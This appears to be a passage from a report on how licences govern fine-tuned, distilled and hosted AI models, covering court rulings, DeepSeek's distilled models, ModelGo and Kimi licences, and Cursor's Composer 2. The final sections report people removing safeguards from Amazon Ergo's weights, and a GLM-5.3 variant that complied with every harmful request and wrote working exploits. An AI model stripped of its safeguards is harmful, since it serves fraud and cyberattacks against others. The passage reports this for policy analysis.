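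A week after the High Court's decision, a Munich court reached a different result in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, which represents songwriters, showed that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the lyrics were present in the model's weights and that this counted as copying, even though no part of the file contained them as readable text. It also held that Germany's text and data mining exception did not cover this copying. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

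The difference in evidence makes the Munich and English decisions easier to reconcile. The Munich court had proof that people could retrieve particular works from the model, while the English judge found that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's works. The courts may still disagree about what counts as storing a work.

The English reasoning would help someone who trains a student model on the outputs of A's model. If a model is not a copy of a work merely because the work influenced it, then the student is not a copy of A's model merely because A's model influenced it. The reasoning would also help the maker of a separate adapter, because the adapter's numbers depend on the base weights without reproducing them. It would help B much less, because B started by copying A's whole file.

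The Munich reasoning gives the songwriters a claim over any model that contains their lyrics, but it does not give A a copyright in the weights. If a fine-tune or quantised copy keeps those lyrics, its distributor could need the songwriters' permission as well as A's. A's licence cannot grant the songwriters' permission, however broadly it defines a derivative.

The Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) is closer to a dispute about licence terms. Programmers had published code on GitHub, a software-sharing site, under open-source licences that usually required people to keep the author's name and copyright notice. GitHub and OpenAI trained their coding tools on that code. The programmers said the tools sometimes reproduced it almost word for word without the notices. They sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on removing copyright information, as Neo4j had.

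On 16 September 2026 the court ruled against the programmers. It held that they faced enough risk of injury to sue, but that their allegations did not describe any removal. To remove information, someone must take it off a copy of an existing protected work. On the programmers' own account, the tools created new works that had never contained the notices. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), a commentary by a trade group that filed a brief supporting the defendants, acknowledges that similar output can still be evidence that someone removed a notice.

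The programmers also argued that the Act applied to what happened to their code as an input to the AI tools. The Ninth Circuit refused to consider this argument because they had not properly raised it earlier. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that they had not given the court enough notice of the theory. The court therefore did not decide whether a company breaks the Act by stripping notices from code before training on it.

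By analogy, a student model that never carried its teacher's licence would not violate the Act merely because the licence is missing. Someone who deletes the licence from A's original weights and uploads them, however, has removed information from an existing copy. The judge in the Neo4j case treated replacing a licence as removal. But A could rely on the Act only if copyright protects the weights, because the Act concerns information attached to protected works.

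The appeal also did not cover two claims for breach of contract, which remain part of the programmers' case. They could lead to a ruling on whether an open-source licence binds a company that trains a model on the licensed code. Such a ruling would be useful to A, although the programmers have the advantage that people wrote their code.

No court appears to have decided whether a model's licence binds the maker of a descendant. At the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms, even though people were using open image generators to make sexual images of others without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that made such images, but under public law rather than a model licence. Meta asserted a copyright in March 2023, when it sent notices demanding the removal of unofficial copies of its first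 Llama model, but it gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices.

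## DeepSeek-R1, ModelGo and distilled models

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, together with six smaller models. It made each of these by taking the weights of a Qwen or Llama model and training them further on examples prepared with its own models, including R1. The Qwen or Llama terms therefore came with the copied weights, but any terms on R1 could have applied to the smaller models only through R1's outputs.

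### How DeepSeek made the students

DeepSeek describes the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started with V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights, and improved its reasoning by rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics, coding and logic. Before this training was complete, DeepSeek had the model generate several worked solutions to each of a large set of problems and kept only the correct ones. It also threw out solutions that mixed languages or were hard to read, which left about 600,000 examples. DeepSeek added roughly 200,000 more on other subjects, such as writing and translation, partly by reusing data it had used to train its V3 model.

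The full set has 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek produced each student by fine-tuning a Qwen or Llama model on the set for two or three passes. The training used only the text and not the teacher's weights, so it would have worked the same way if those weights had been secret.

| Student | Starting weights | Licence on the starting weights | Licence on the teacher |
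|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B and Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math in the same sizes | Apache 2.0 | MIT |
| Qwen-14B and Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5 in the same sizes | Apache 2.0 | MIT |
| Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 licence | MIT |
| Llama-70B | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Llama 3.3 licence | MIT |

The student models gained a great deal of ability from training on the text. For comparison, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The student of the same size, trained on the examples instead, scored 72.6%. A developer who spends heavily on a teacher therefore has a commercial reason to want licence terms that cover the teacher's outputs.

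Much of R1's safety training did not carry over to the distilled models. DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid harmful answers in a second round of reinforcement learning, after it had collected the examples used to train the distilled models, and it did not give those models a similar round. The examples reused from V3 may have taught them some refusals. The distilled Llama-70B may also have kept some from Meta's training, because it was the only one that started from a model Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

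### Which terms the students carry

In documentation reproduced in DeepInfra's *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B*, DeepSeek puts the weights under the MIT licence and expressly allows "distillation for training other LLMs". It also notes that the Qwen models were "originally" under Apache 2.0 and the Llama models under Meta's licences. Despite the word "originally", DeepSeek's licence has not replaced the older ones, because each distilled model is a full fine-tune of a Qwen or Llama model and so a modified copy of it.

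Discussing a different licence in *For Approval*, Michael Dolan (2026) of the Linux Foundation explains that a distributor can grant only the rights it holds or can pass on, and that relabelling someone else's component does not change the terms its owner set. DeepSeek can offer its own changes under the MIT licence, but it published them already combined with Meta's weights, so Meta's terms also apply to the files.

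Distributors label the distilled Llama models differently. DeepSeek tags its 70B model "mit". Unsloth AI tags *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*, its re-upload of DeepSeek's 8B model, "llama3.1". NVIDIA's *deepseek r1 distill llama 8b* lists both licences and adds the notice "Built with Llama". NVIDIA's labelling is the most accurate, and Chae and colleagues likewise treat DeepSeek's distilled models as subject to both the MIT licence and the terms of their base models. Meta's licences for Llama 3.1 and 3.3 also require the name of such a model to begin with "Llama", but DeepSeek's names begin with "DeepSeek" and include "Llama" only later.

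The distilled Qwen models raise fewer difficulties. Apache 2.0 lets DeepSeek publish a modified version under different terms, so the MIT label is nearly right. However, anyone who redistributes the weights should include a copy of Apache 2.0 and keep the original notices.

R1's MIT licence added no restrictions to any of the six distilled models. It requires a notice on copies of the software or substantial portions of it, and a worked solution to a mathematics problem that R1 generates is not a portion of R1. DeepSeek also owned R1, so it didn't need anyone's permission to train other models on R1's outputs.

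If another company had made the same students from V3 in December 2024, it could have faced different licence terms. V3's licence, copied in ScanCode LicenseDB, used BigScience's definition of derivatives, so even a student built on Qwen would have had to carry V3's list of forbidden uses. Qwen's licence, Apache 2.0, has no such list, and the student would contain none of V3's weights, so the restrictions would have applied only because the student was trained on text V3 generated.

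### The ModelGo share-alike licence

A licence can try to attach copyleft to outputs in the same way. Moming Duan, whose team built MG Analyzer, submitted the ModelGo family of licences to the Open Source Initiative (OSI) in February 2025. A Singapore law firm drafted them for the National University of Singapore. Like the Creative Commons licences, they let an owner choose from standard conditions. MG0 imposes almost none, MG-BY requires credit and a copy of the licence, and MG-BY-SA ("share-alike") adds copyleft.

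Duan thought that model owners could not control distillation under ordinary open-source licences, because these do not define outputs or the transfer of knowledge between models. That July, Duan, Du and colleagues (2025) presented *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire* at a conference. The paper listed some opposing views. One was that distillation creates no derivative work, because outputs are not part of the original model.

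The ModelGo drafts defined "Derivative Materials" to include distilled models, in wording close to BigScience's. All three licences shared this definition, but its effects were very different. MG0 places no conditions on people who publish derivatives, so the wide definition only extended its permission. Under MG-BY-SA, the definition meant that anyone who published a model distilled from the licensed one had to license it under MG-BY-SA too.

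In early December 2025 Josh Berkus, an OSI board member, asked the public review list for opinions on the clause, in a message quoted in Duan's reply, *Output derivatives clause* (2025). Berkus asked whether a licence could meet the Open Source Definition if it allowed distillation but put conditions on the result. Berkus was particularly concerned about Rule 9 of the definition, which protects other software, and about the freedom to run a program for any purpose. Berkus also asked whether the clause had any effect under copyright law, since American courts had allowed companies to train models on protected works without following their licences, and whether, leaving that legal question aside, the wording would do what it was meant to do. Berkus knew of no earlier attempt to write a copyleft licence specifically for models.

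Duan (2025) responded within days, submitting new texts of MG0 and MG-BY on 8 December in *ModelGo Attribution License, Version 2.0*. The new texts exclude distilled models from Derivative Materials. Duan also planned to withdraw MG-BY-SA, having found no clear gap for it to fill and because a reviewer was concerned about its duty to share a model in the "preferred form" for making changes.

A week later Duan withdrew the licence and gave fuller reasons. Press reports that Meta had used Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen to develop a closed model called Avocado had made Duan wonder whether copyleft could stop companies doing this. But Duan now thought such a licence would be hard to make work under copyright law, and that there was "no reliable way to verify whether distillation has actually occurred". The licence probably did not meet the Open Source Definition either.

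The copyright problem is more serious than the difficulty of detecting distillation, because even a perfect test would only help an owner prove what happened and would not give the owner a right to object. Software copyleft also covers conduct that outsiders can rarely see, such as copying GPL code into a closed program, but it is still useful because many companies comply voluntarily and others leave evidence. Distillers leave evidence too, as DeepSeek did when it named both the teacher and the base model in the titles of its distilled models.

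Duan still worried that if competitors could distil any open-weight model without giving anything back, developers might stop publishing weights and instead sell access under contracts that forbid distillation. Duan acknowledged that DeepSeek and Qwen's move from custom licences to standard open-source ones was some evidence against this.

Berkus encouraged Duan to continue. *Output derivatives clause* (Chestek, 2025) reproduces an exchange in which Berkus wrote that the limits of copyright on outputs might make such a licence impossible, and that people should establish this definitively. Pamela Chestek, a lawyer who takes part in the reviews, added that the exercise had helped everyone think through the problem.

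### The redraft of April 2026

Duan returned with a new MG-BY-SA in April 2026. In *Output derivatives clause*, Duan (2026) now accepted that the licence did not fit the Open Source Definition but thought some developers might want it anyway. One motive was that many datasets on Hugging Face do not name the model that generated them, and people then use those datasets to train models under other licences.

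The redraft distinguishes "Derivative Materials" from "Extracted Models". Derivative Materials are improvements, modifications and derivative works, but not models made by transferring patterns from outputs. A model made that way is an Extracted Model if its developer wanted it to behave like the original. Anyone who distributes a model of either kind must license it under MG-BY-SA and supply it in the form preferred for adapting it. An Extracted Model must also come with a notice that it learned from the outputs of a model under this licence.

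This arrangement is more accurate than the first draft, which classed a student model as a derivative even though it might share no weights with its teacher. It also lets a court strike out the rule on Extracted Models and leave the rule on fine-tunes intact. The rule on students is no easier to enforce, however, because reclassifying them gives the teacher's owner no new right over them.

The purpose requirement excludes some models, such as the insecure-code detector that BigCode's licence arguably covers. That detector would be neither a Derivative Material nor an Extracted Model here, because its developer does not want it to behave like the original model.

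The redraft is less clear about student models that learn from more than the teacher's text. The first version mentioned weights and activations as well as outputs, but the redraft's definition of Extracted Models mentions only outputs. If a developer trains a student to match the teacher's internal values, the teacher's owner would have to argue that those values are outputs. That argument is plausible because the licence defines an output as any information or data generated by operating the model.

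The exclusion that Duan added in December creates a different problem for MG0 and MG-BY. DeepSeek made R1 partly by fine-tuning V3-Base on examples that a more advanced version of the same model had written. If a developer does this with a model under MG-BY, the result contains the licensed weights, but the developer has also transferred patterns from the model's outputs. Read literally, the exclusion therefore removes the result from Derivative Materials, so MG-BY would neither require credit for the fine-tune nor clearly permit anyone to publish it. A court would probably limit the exclusion to models made from outputs alone, but it would be safer to state that limit in the licence.

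### The reviews of MG0, MG-BY and OpenMDW

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) was still reviewing the two permissive ModelGo licences in January 2026 (Open Source Initiative, 2026). The minutes of its *2025-12-19 Board Meeting* (2025) describe them as the first "serious" open-source AI licences the OSI had received.

By then the ModelGo licences imposed no conditions on outputs, but a clause limiting the owner's liability still mentioned them. A software licence does not cover a program's output unless the output is itself a derivative work, and Chestek objected even to this clause, fearing it would make people wonder whether they needed permission to create outputs. Duan kept it because AI agents now write code and run it automatically, which makes harm from outputs more likely.

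In July 2026 Duan complained that the review had stalled and asked for an answer, "whether the final outcome is approval or rejection". McCoy Smith replied for the licensing committee in *3rd Resubmission* (2026) that the many revisions had caused some of the delay, and that MG0 and MG-BY were on the agenda for the board's 24 September meeting. The board does not appear to have published a decision on either.

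The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW licence covers a model's weights and any code, data and documentation the developer supplies under it, but puts no conditions on the model's outputs. According to Dolan, its only affirmative duty is to keep notices when distributing the material. Training a student on an OpenMDW model's answers therefore creates no obligations to the teacher's developer under the licence, whoever trains the student and however closely it imitates the teacher.

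Developers have adopted OpenMDW much faster than ModelGo, which had no users when Duan resubmitted it in December 2025. The OpenMDW project's own survey, *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), found 48 groups of models released under the licence by the end of August 2026. NVIDIA released 30 of them. It had announced in May that it would use version 1.1 for future releases in four model families.

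The OSI was reviewing OpenMDW 1.1 in August 2026 and had not approved it. The main dispute was over a clause on lawsuits, not over outputs. A user who sues, claiming that the licensed material infringes a copyright or patent, loses the licence to that material, unless the suit responds to someone else's. Critics objected that open-source licences usually end a user's licence only over patent suits. The clause could affect distillation indirectly. If a company released a student model under OpenMDW and the teacher's owner sued, claiming that the student infringed its copyright, the owner could pursue the claim but would lose its permission to use the student.

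### Whom an output clause could bind

The April version of MG-BY-SA is a good test of how far terms on outputs can extend, because its wording clearly covers student models. Suppose A publishes a mathematics model under this licence. B clicks to accept the licence, downloads the weights and uses the model to generate 800,000 worked solutions. B then trains a Qwen model on those solutions to imitate A's model, and publishes the resulting student model under the MIT licence.

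A has a reasonable contract claim. B saw the terms, agreed to them and received a copy of the model in return. The student model is an Extracted Model, and B has published it under the wrong licence. A participant in *Distillation and OSS Licensing* defended output clauses on this basis. The duty comes from B's agreement, so it does not matter whether anyone owns a copyright in the solutions.

Copyright would add little to A's claim. The student contains none of A's weights, so B does not copy them by publishing it, even if copyright protects them. A could argue that B was allowed to run the model only while following the licence, and so infringed copyright by generating the solutions. Blizzard made a similar argument against the maker of the automatic-play program, saying that players who used it infringed copyright. A's argument has the same weakness, because the rule B broke is about releasing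 a different model, not copying A's.

Even the contract claim could fail in the United States if federal copyright law overrides it. Henderson and Lemley thought this risk especially high for bans on training competing models. MG-BY-SA is less restrictive than a ban because it lets B train and sell the student model. But A would still be using standard terms to control material that copyright leaves others free to use, which is what Judge Alsup objected to in X's case against Bright Data.

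A's position is weaker if B pays a hosting company for access to the model instead of downloading the weights. B then has a contract with the host. MG-BY-SA treats hosting as distribution and requires the host to provide a copy of the licence, so B may have seen A's terms. If the host left them out, A would have to show that B agreed to them in some other way.

A's claim is weakest against a student made by someone who never dealt with A or a host. Suppose B posts the 800,000 solutions online instead of training a model, and C trains a student on them and publishes it. C has not agreed to any terms and has copied none of A's weights. The solutions are probably not protected by copyright, because a model wrote them. If a person did contribute enough for copyright to apply, it would more likely belong to B, who wrote the prompts, than to A. Even then, C might be allowed to copy the solutions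 for training under fair use in the United States or the data mining exceptions in the EU and Japan.

The redraft does not cover C either. It defines an Extracted Model as one that "You" create, and "You" are the person entering into the licence. People accept the licence by exercising the rights it grants, and C exercises none of them. B may not have broken the licence by posting the solutions, because the licence's conditions apply to people who distribute models and their supporting materials, not outputs. A company that wants to avoid the share-alike duty could therefore publish the solutions and leave the training to someone else, though a court might treat the two as one party if they had planned it together.

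C's situation is common, and a developer can be in it by accident. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that some of the web pages used to train V3-Base contained large numbers of answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek denies deliberately adding such answers in the final phase of that training. If a model's terms could bind anyone who trained on its outputs, every developer that collects text from the web might be subject to the licences of dozens of models without knowing which. The SmolLM developers knew that Llama had written their conversations, but a developer who downloads those conversations under their Apache 2.0 label might not know this.

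### Rule 9 and the graphics-software comparison

Rule 9 of the Open Source Definition forbids a licence from restricting other software distributed with the licensed program. Its example is a licence that requires every other program on the same disc to be open source. The GPL satisfies the rule because its copyleft applies only to works based on the GPL program, not to unrelated programs distributed with it.

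Read literally, rule 9 hardly affects MG-BY-SA, because B would usually publish the student separately from A's model. If B distributed both in one package, the licence would set terms for a second model that contains nothing from the first, which would break the rule. In the OpenMDW review, Dolan also read rule 9 as covering only software that accompanies the licensed work. The objection to output clauses depends more on the rule's purpose, which is to stop a licence from controlling works that are merely connected with the program.

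Someone on the OSI forum compared output clauses to a drawing program's licence that sets conditions on every picture made with the program. This comparison relies on that purpose. The participant who defended output clauses replied that they cover only new models that depend on the licensed one, and only if the developer has agreed to this. That is a fair distinction, and the redraft also requires the developer to have intended the student model to behave like the original.

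That requirement also conflicts with the freedom to imitate, which open-source programmers have always had. The GNU Project began as an effort to write a free system compatible with Unix, a proprietary operating system, without using its code. If a licence could claim every program written to behave like the licensed one, the owners of proprietary software could use such a clause against free replacements. Distillation needs much less independent work than rewriting Unix did, since the student learns from billions of tokens that the teacher produced. This may justify a different rule for models, but that rule would go beyond copyleft as programmers have understood it.

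A could try to extend the licence to C by requiring everyone who publishes the model's outputs to attach the licence to them. C would then at least have notice of the terms. But the licence would also apply to any homework answer or advertisement the model wrote, and A would be in the same position as the owner of the drawing program.

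## Composer 2, Kimi K2.5 and hosted fine-tunes

A company that fine-tunes a model does not have to publish the result. Many companies keep the new weights on servers and sell access, so customers can use the model without receiving a copy. Although such a fine-tune clearly descends from its base model, the company may owe nothing under the base model's licence, because many licences impose duties only on people who distribute copies. The coding model Composer 2 is a well-documented example of a hosted fine-tune.

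### How users found the base model

Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, launched its model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. *Introducing Composer 2*, a Cursor blog post, attributed the model's improvement to "our first continued pretraining run", which means further training of an existing model on a large amount of text. The post did not name that model.

A developer called Fynn identified Composer 2's base model within hours. Fynn recorded Cursor's network traffic and found the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl", according to VentureBeat. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning. Cursor soon blocked this kind of inspection, as it had for its previous model.

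Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed the connection the same day and said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, accepted that Cursor should have mentioned Kimi in its original post. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Moonshot added that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, which hosts models, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

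The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) later described the training. Cursor compared several base models and chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights. It trained the model further on text that was mostly code, then rewarded it for good solutions to coding tasks. This second stage updated all the weights, so Composer 2 is a full fine-tune. It is also much better at coding than Kimi K2.5, scoring 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark compared with 36.0.

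### What the Kimi K2.5 licence required

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under the MIT licence with one added paragraph, which a user quoted in the discussion *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*. The paragraph requires commercial products that use the model "or any derivative works thereof" to prominently display "Kimi K2.5" on their user interface if they have more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), for the earlier Kimi K2, has the same paragraph with that model's name.

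Cursor was well above the revenue threshold. *How Good is Cursor's Composer 2?*, by offthegridxp, reports that the company's revenue had reached a rate of $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, by February 2026. The licence sets no minimum for how much of the original a derivative work must keep, so Cursor could not avoid the paragraph by arguing that it had supplied three quarters of the computing.

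The rest of the MIT licence requires much less. Its notice requirement applies only to copies, and Cursor's customers don't receive any. Moonshot's added paragraph applies when a company uses the model in a product, so it covers a hosted fine-tune that nobody outside the company can download.

Whether Cursor broke this requirement depends on its commercial arrangement, because a model's owner can offer different terms to different customers. VentureBeat thought Cursor might not originally have met the attribution terms, but Moonshot described the use as authorised. Neither Cursor nor Moonshot appears to have published the agreement, so it is unclear whether it waived the display requirement, or whether Cursor was a party to it or only a customer of Fireworks.

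The blogger deepakness, in *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*, adds that several people at Moonshot posted that Cursor never asked them for a licence, and that these posts then disappeared. The people who posted may not have known about the arrangement with Fireworks. The deletions do not show that the companies made a deal afterwards, though some people speculated that they did.

The technical report also shows that Cursor ran the training on its own system and, after each step, uploaded the changes to shared storage. Fireworks downloaded them, rebuilt the updated weights and used them to generate the next attempts at coding tasks. Cursor therefore had a working copy of the weights, not just access to a model on Fireworks' servers. The ordinary licence would have covered that copy unless the terms of the partnership replaced it.

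### When hosting triggers a duty

The GPLv3's duty to share source begins when someone "conveys" a work, which means enabling others to make or receive copies. If Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 under that licence instead, Cursor could have sold access to Composer 2 without giving its customers the weights or telling them about Kimi. Sending the weights to Fireworks would probably not have changed this, because the GPLv3 does not require a company to release its changes when it gives its modified version to a contractor that runs it solely on the company's behalf.

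The AGPL also requires anyone who modifies a program that people use over a network to offer those users the modified source free of charge. Composer 2 is a modified version of Kimi K2.5, so under the AGPL Cursor would probably have had to offer its customers the source, including the weights if a court treated them as source code.

Cursor could have countered that its customers interact with its server software, which passes their text to the model, and not with the model itself. The AGPL's network clause applies only if the modified version "supports such interaction", and a file of weights cannot receive messages. This reading would make the clause easy to avoid, since a company could put a small program of its own between any AGPL program and its users. But the drafters had complete network programs in mind, and nobody can be sure how a court would apply the clause to a model.

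The case for covering hosting is stronger in licences with use restrictions, because someone can write fraudulent emails just as well with a hosted model as with a downloaded one. The Open RAIL-M and Google's terms for its older Gemma models therefore treat hosting as distribution. If Cursor had started from one of those Gemma models, Google's flow-down clause would have applied to its agreement with customers. Google's only allowance for hosting is that the company need not include the text file that must accompany downloaded copies. Google's terms are also written to bind anyone who uses a Gemma derivative through a hosted service, though a customer who never saw them could dispute that.

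ModelGo's share-alike licence, MG-BY-SA, goes further than the AGPL. It counts hosting as distribution and requires distributors to supply the model in adaptable form. If Kimi K2.5 had carried this licence, Cursor would have had to offer Composer 2's weights to every subscriber, including competitors. Read literally, the duty also applies to a company that hosts the original model unchanged, which the AGPL's network clause does not cover. Duan cited Cursor's failure to disclose its use of Kimi as one reason for the April 2026 redraft.

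| Licence on the base model | Does hosting a large commercial fine-tune create duties to users? | What the company must provide |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | No | Nothing |
| Kimi K2.5's modified MIT | Yes | The name "Kimi K2.5" on the interface |
| GPLv3 | No | Nothing |
| AGPLv3 | Probably | An offer of the source, perhaps including the weights |
| Open RAIL-M | Yes | The use restrictions and a copy of the licence |
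| Gemma Terms of Use | Yes | The use restrictions, notice of them and a copy of the terms |
| MG-BY-SA | Yes | The licence, notices and the weights |

### Licences aimed at hosting companies

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its licence keeps the display requirement for large products and adds a rule for "Model as a Service" businesses, which give outsiders access to a language model in a way that lets them control its inputs, settings or training data. If such a company and its affiliates together have revenue above $20 million in any 12 months, the company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 or a derivative commercially.

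The threshold counts all the group's revenue, not just revenue from Kimi. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, points out that a start-up earning $19 million entirely from hosting models would not need an agreement, while a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue might need one before it served its first K3 customer. The rule also covers uses of K3 other than hosting it. If that cloud company used K3 only to answer its own customers' billing questions, it would still need an agreement because it hosts other models, whereas a bank could run the same customer-service system without one.

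Alibaba set a higher threshold for its largest Qwen3.8 model but covered more kinds of business. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that, under the Qwen3.8-Max licence, a company needs a separate licence if it offers a model service or an "AI work assistant" and has revenue above $50 million in any 12 months. Huxiu explains that "AI work assistant" mainly means tools for programming and office work, and that the licence lists Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples.

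| Licence | Businesses that need a separate agreement | Revenue threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Model services | $20 million for the whole group over 12 months |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Model services and AI work assistants | $50 million for the whole group over 12 months |
| Qwen Community License 1.0 | Model services and AI work assistants | None |
| MiniMax M3 | Any commercial product | $20 million a year from the related products or services |

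Under the Kimi K3 licence, the definition of a model service excludes products for end users that offer the model only within "specific features or harnesses". Cursor's coding program would probably qualify for this exclusion, since a harness is the software that supplies a model with instructions and tools. The exclusion fits less well if customers can build their own agents on the model, as Cursor now allows with Composer 2.5. Under the Qwen3.8-Max licence, by contrast, Cursor would need permission simply because it sells a coding assistant and is large enough.

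Moonshot also exempted companies that use K3 through one of its "certified inference partners" from the display requirement and the need for a separate agreement. Such an exemption would have settled much of the argument about Composer 2. If Fireworks were a certified partner, Cursor could rely on the exemption for a model it used through Fireworks, though perhaps not for a copy of the weights on its own machines.

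### Whether the terms protect safety or income

These thresholds exist mainly to earn money. The only rule about conduct in Kimi K3's licence is that users must obey the law. A small hosting company can sell K3 to anyone without Moonshot's agreement, and a person running it on private computers faces no additional restrictions. Only the companies with the most revenue must negotiate, whatever their customers do with the model.

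Reports about the negotiations also mostly concern money. According to Huxiu, Reuters reported in August that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about K3 and wanted up to 30% of the revenue from related services. DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, confirmed that it had a commercial agreement with Moonshot, which included help running the model and early access to the next one. Such benefits may matter more than the licence's legal force, since a company that wants the next Kimi model early has a reason to pay even if copyright does not protect the current weights.

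Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. But Huxiu reports that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of access to models, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025, well below the threshold. Hosting companies offered K3 despite the terms. Willison found seven providers offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released the weights, most at Moonshot's own price.

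Agreements with hosting companies could still improve safety, because a host can monitor requests and cut off a customer who uses the model for fraud. The developer of a downloaded model can do neither. Moonshot could require hosts to do both in its separate agreements, but the public licence does not, and any such rule would miss companies below the threshold. Moonshot has taken at least one safety measure that applies to everyone who downloads the model, regardless of the licence. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights of K3's successor.

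### What users can learn about a hosted model

Users of a hosted model cannot compare its weights with those of possible base models, as they could with a downloaded fine-tune, so they depend on what the company discloses or accidentally reveals. Fynn identified Kimi K2.5 only because Cursor had left that name in an internal label, which a company can easily change.

Some licences would let users of a hosted fine-tune find out its base model. A customer who received Google's terms with a hosted model would know that it came from Gemma. The display requirement for Kimi K2.5 has the same effect in large products, unless a private agreement removes it. The GPL and the ordinary MIT licence would give users of a hosted fine-tune no right to know its base model.

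Cursor now discloses more about Composer's base model. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, on Cursor's website, Rush names Kimi K2.5 as the base and thanks its developers. Cursor's *Composer* page states that Composer 2.5 has the same base and that Cursor's own training accounts for 85% of the computing. A customer still cannot tell from these statements whether Cursor's training weakened any of Moonshot's safety training. The disclosures are also on web pages, whereas Moonshot's standard licence requires the model's name to appear in the product's user interface.

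Customers may want to know a model's origin for reasons unrelated to its licence. According to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), a November 2026 report by two US House committees disclosed that Cursor planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". A business with the same concern could not have identified Composer 2's base model from the launch post. Cursor is now training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. If it offers that model only as a hosted service, customers will have no practical way to check whether it contains another developer's weights.

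## Amazon Ergo and copies with safeguards removed

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released the weights of Ergo, a language model for programming and for running AI agents. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token. Amazon (2026) presented the release as giving customers control, because they could run the model on their own hardware and customise it with their own data. Access to the weights also lets people remove the model's safeguards, such as its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. By the next day, copies altered in this way were circulating on Hugging Face, although Ergo's licence forbids it.

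### What the Ergo licence requires

Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a guide on a German technology site, people may use the model commercially, fine-tune it, pass it on and sell it. They must include the licence with every copy, and an acceptable use policy always applies. The main commercial limit, according to AI Founders' *Amazon's Ergo Is Free to Download* (2026), is that large hosting companies need a separate agreement before they offer Ergo or a customised version of it.

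Amazon's use policy is in the same document as the licence, so anyone who passes on the licence also passes on the list of forbidden uses. Google's policy for its older Gemma models and Alibaba's for Qwen are separate from their licences. A separate policy is especially weak beside a standard open-source licence. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 grants such broad rights that it leaves no room for a separate use policy.

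Amazon forbids fraud and attacks on other people's systems. For decisions about medicine, credit, employment or law, it instead requires human oversight, testing and notices to end users. The clinic from the earlier example could therefore use Ergo to draft explanations of blood tests if a doctor checked them and the clinic tested the system and notified its patients.

The policy also forbids deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. This restricts what a developer does to the model, whereas most use restrictions in earlier licences concern what people do with a model's answers. If copyright protects weights, the owner controls adaptations of them, so this ban could support an infringement claim more easily than a ban on medical advice could.

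Amazon's licence for Ergo contains no rule on whether people may train other models on Ergo's outputs, so a developer who trains a student model on them has no duty under the licence to attach Amazon's terms to the student. The licence also does not specify a governing law or a court.

### The altered copies

KIberblick reported the altered copies on 2 December. It did not count them or test how they behaved, so it is unclear how thoroughly their makers had removed the safeguards. Neither Amazon nor Hugging Face appears to have announced any action over the copies in the days that followed.

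Hugging Face has often left such models online. In July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without safeguards can do some of these things, but its maker may not have designed it for them.

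In early October Hugging Face removed an altered copy of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, whose uploader had openly marketed it for cyberattacks. Other altered models from the same uploader stayed online. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed that one and not others.

Tests of GLM-5.3 show why the safeguards matter. In September, Anthropic found that the model wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request. These tests did not include Ergo, but it is also a strong coding model.

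Ergo's size limits who can use an altered copy. The smallest official version is 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight data-centre graphics cards, depending on the type of card. Few people own such equipment, so many users would have to rent it or find a company willing to host the copy. The rental or hosting company could refuse if it knew what the customer was running.

### Terms, duties and behaviour

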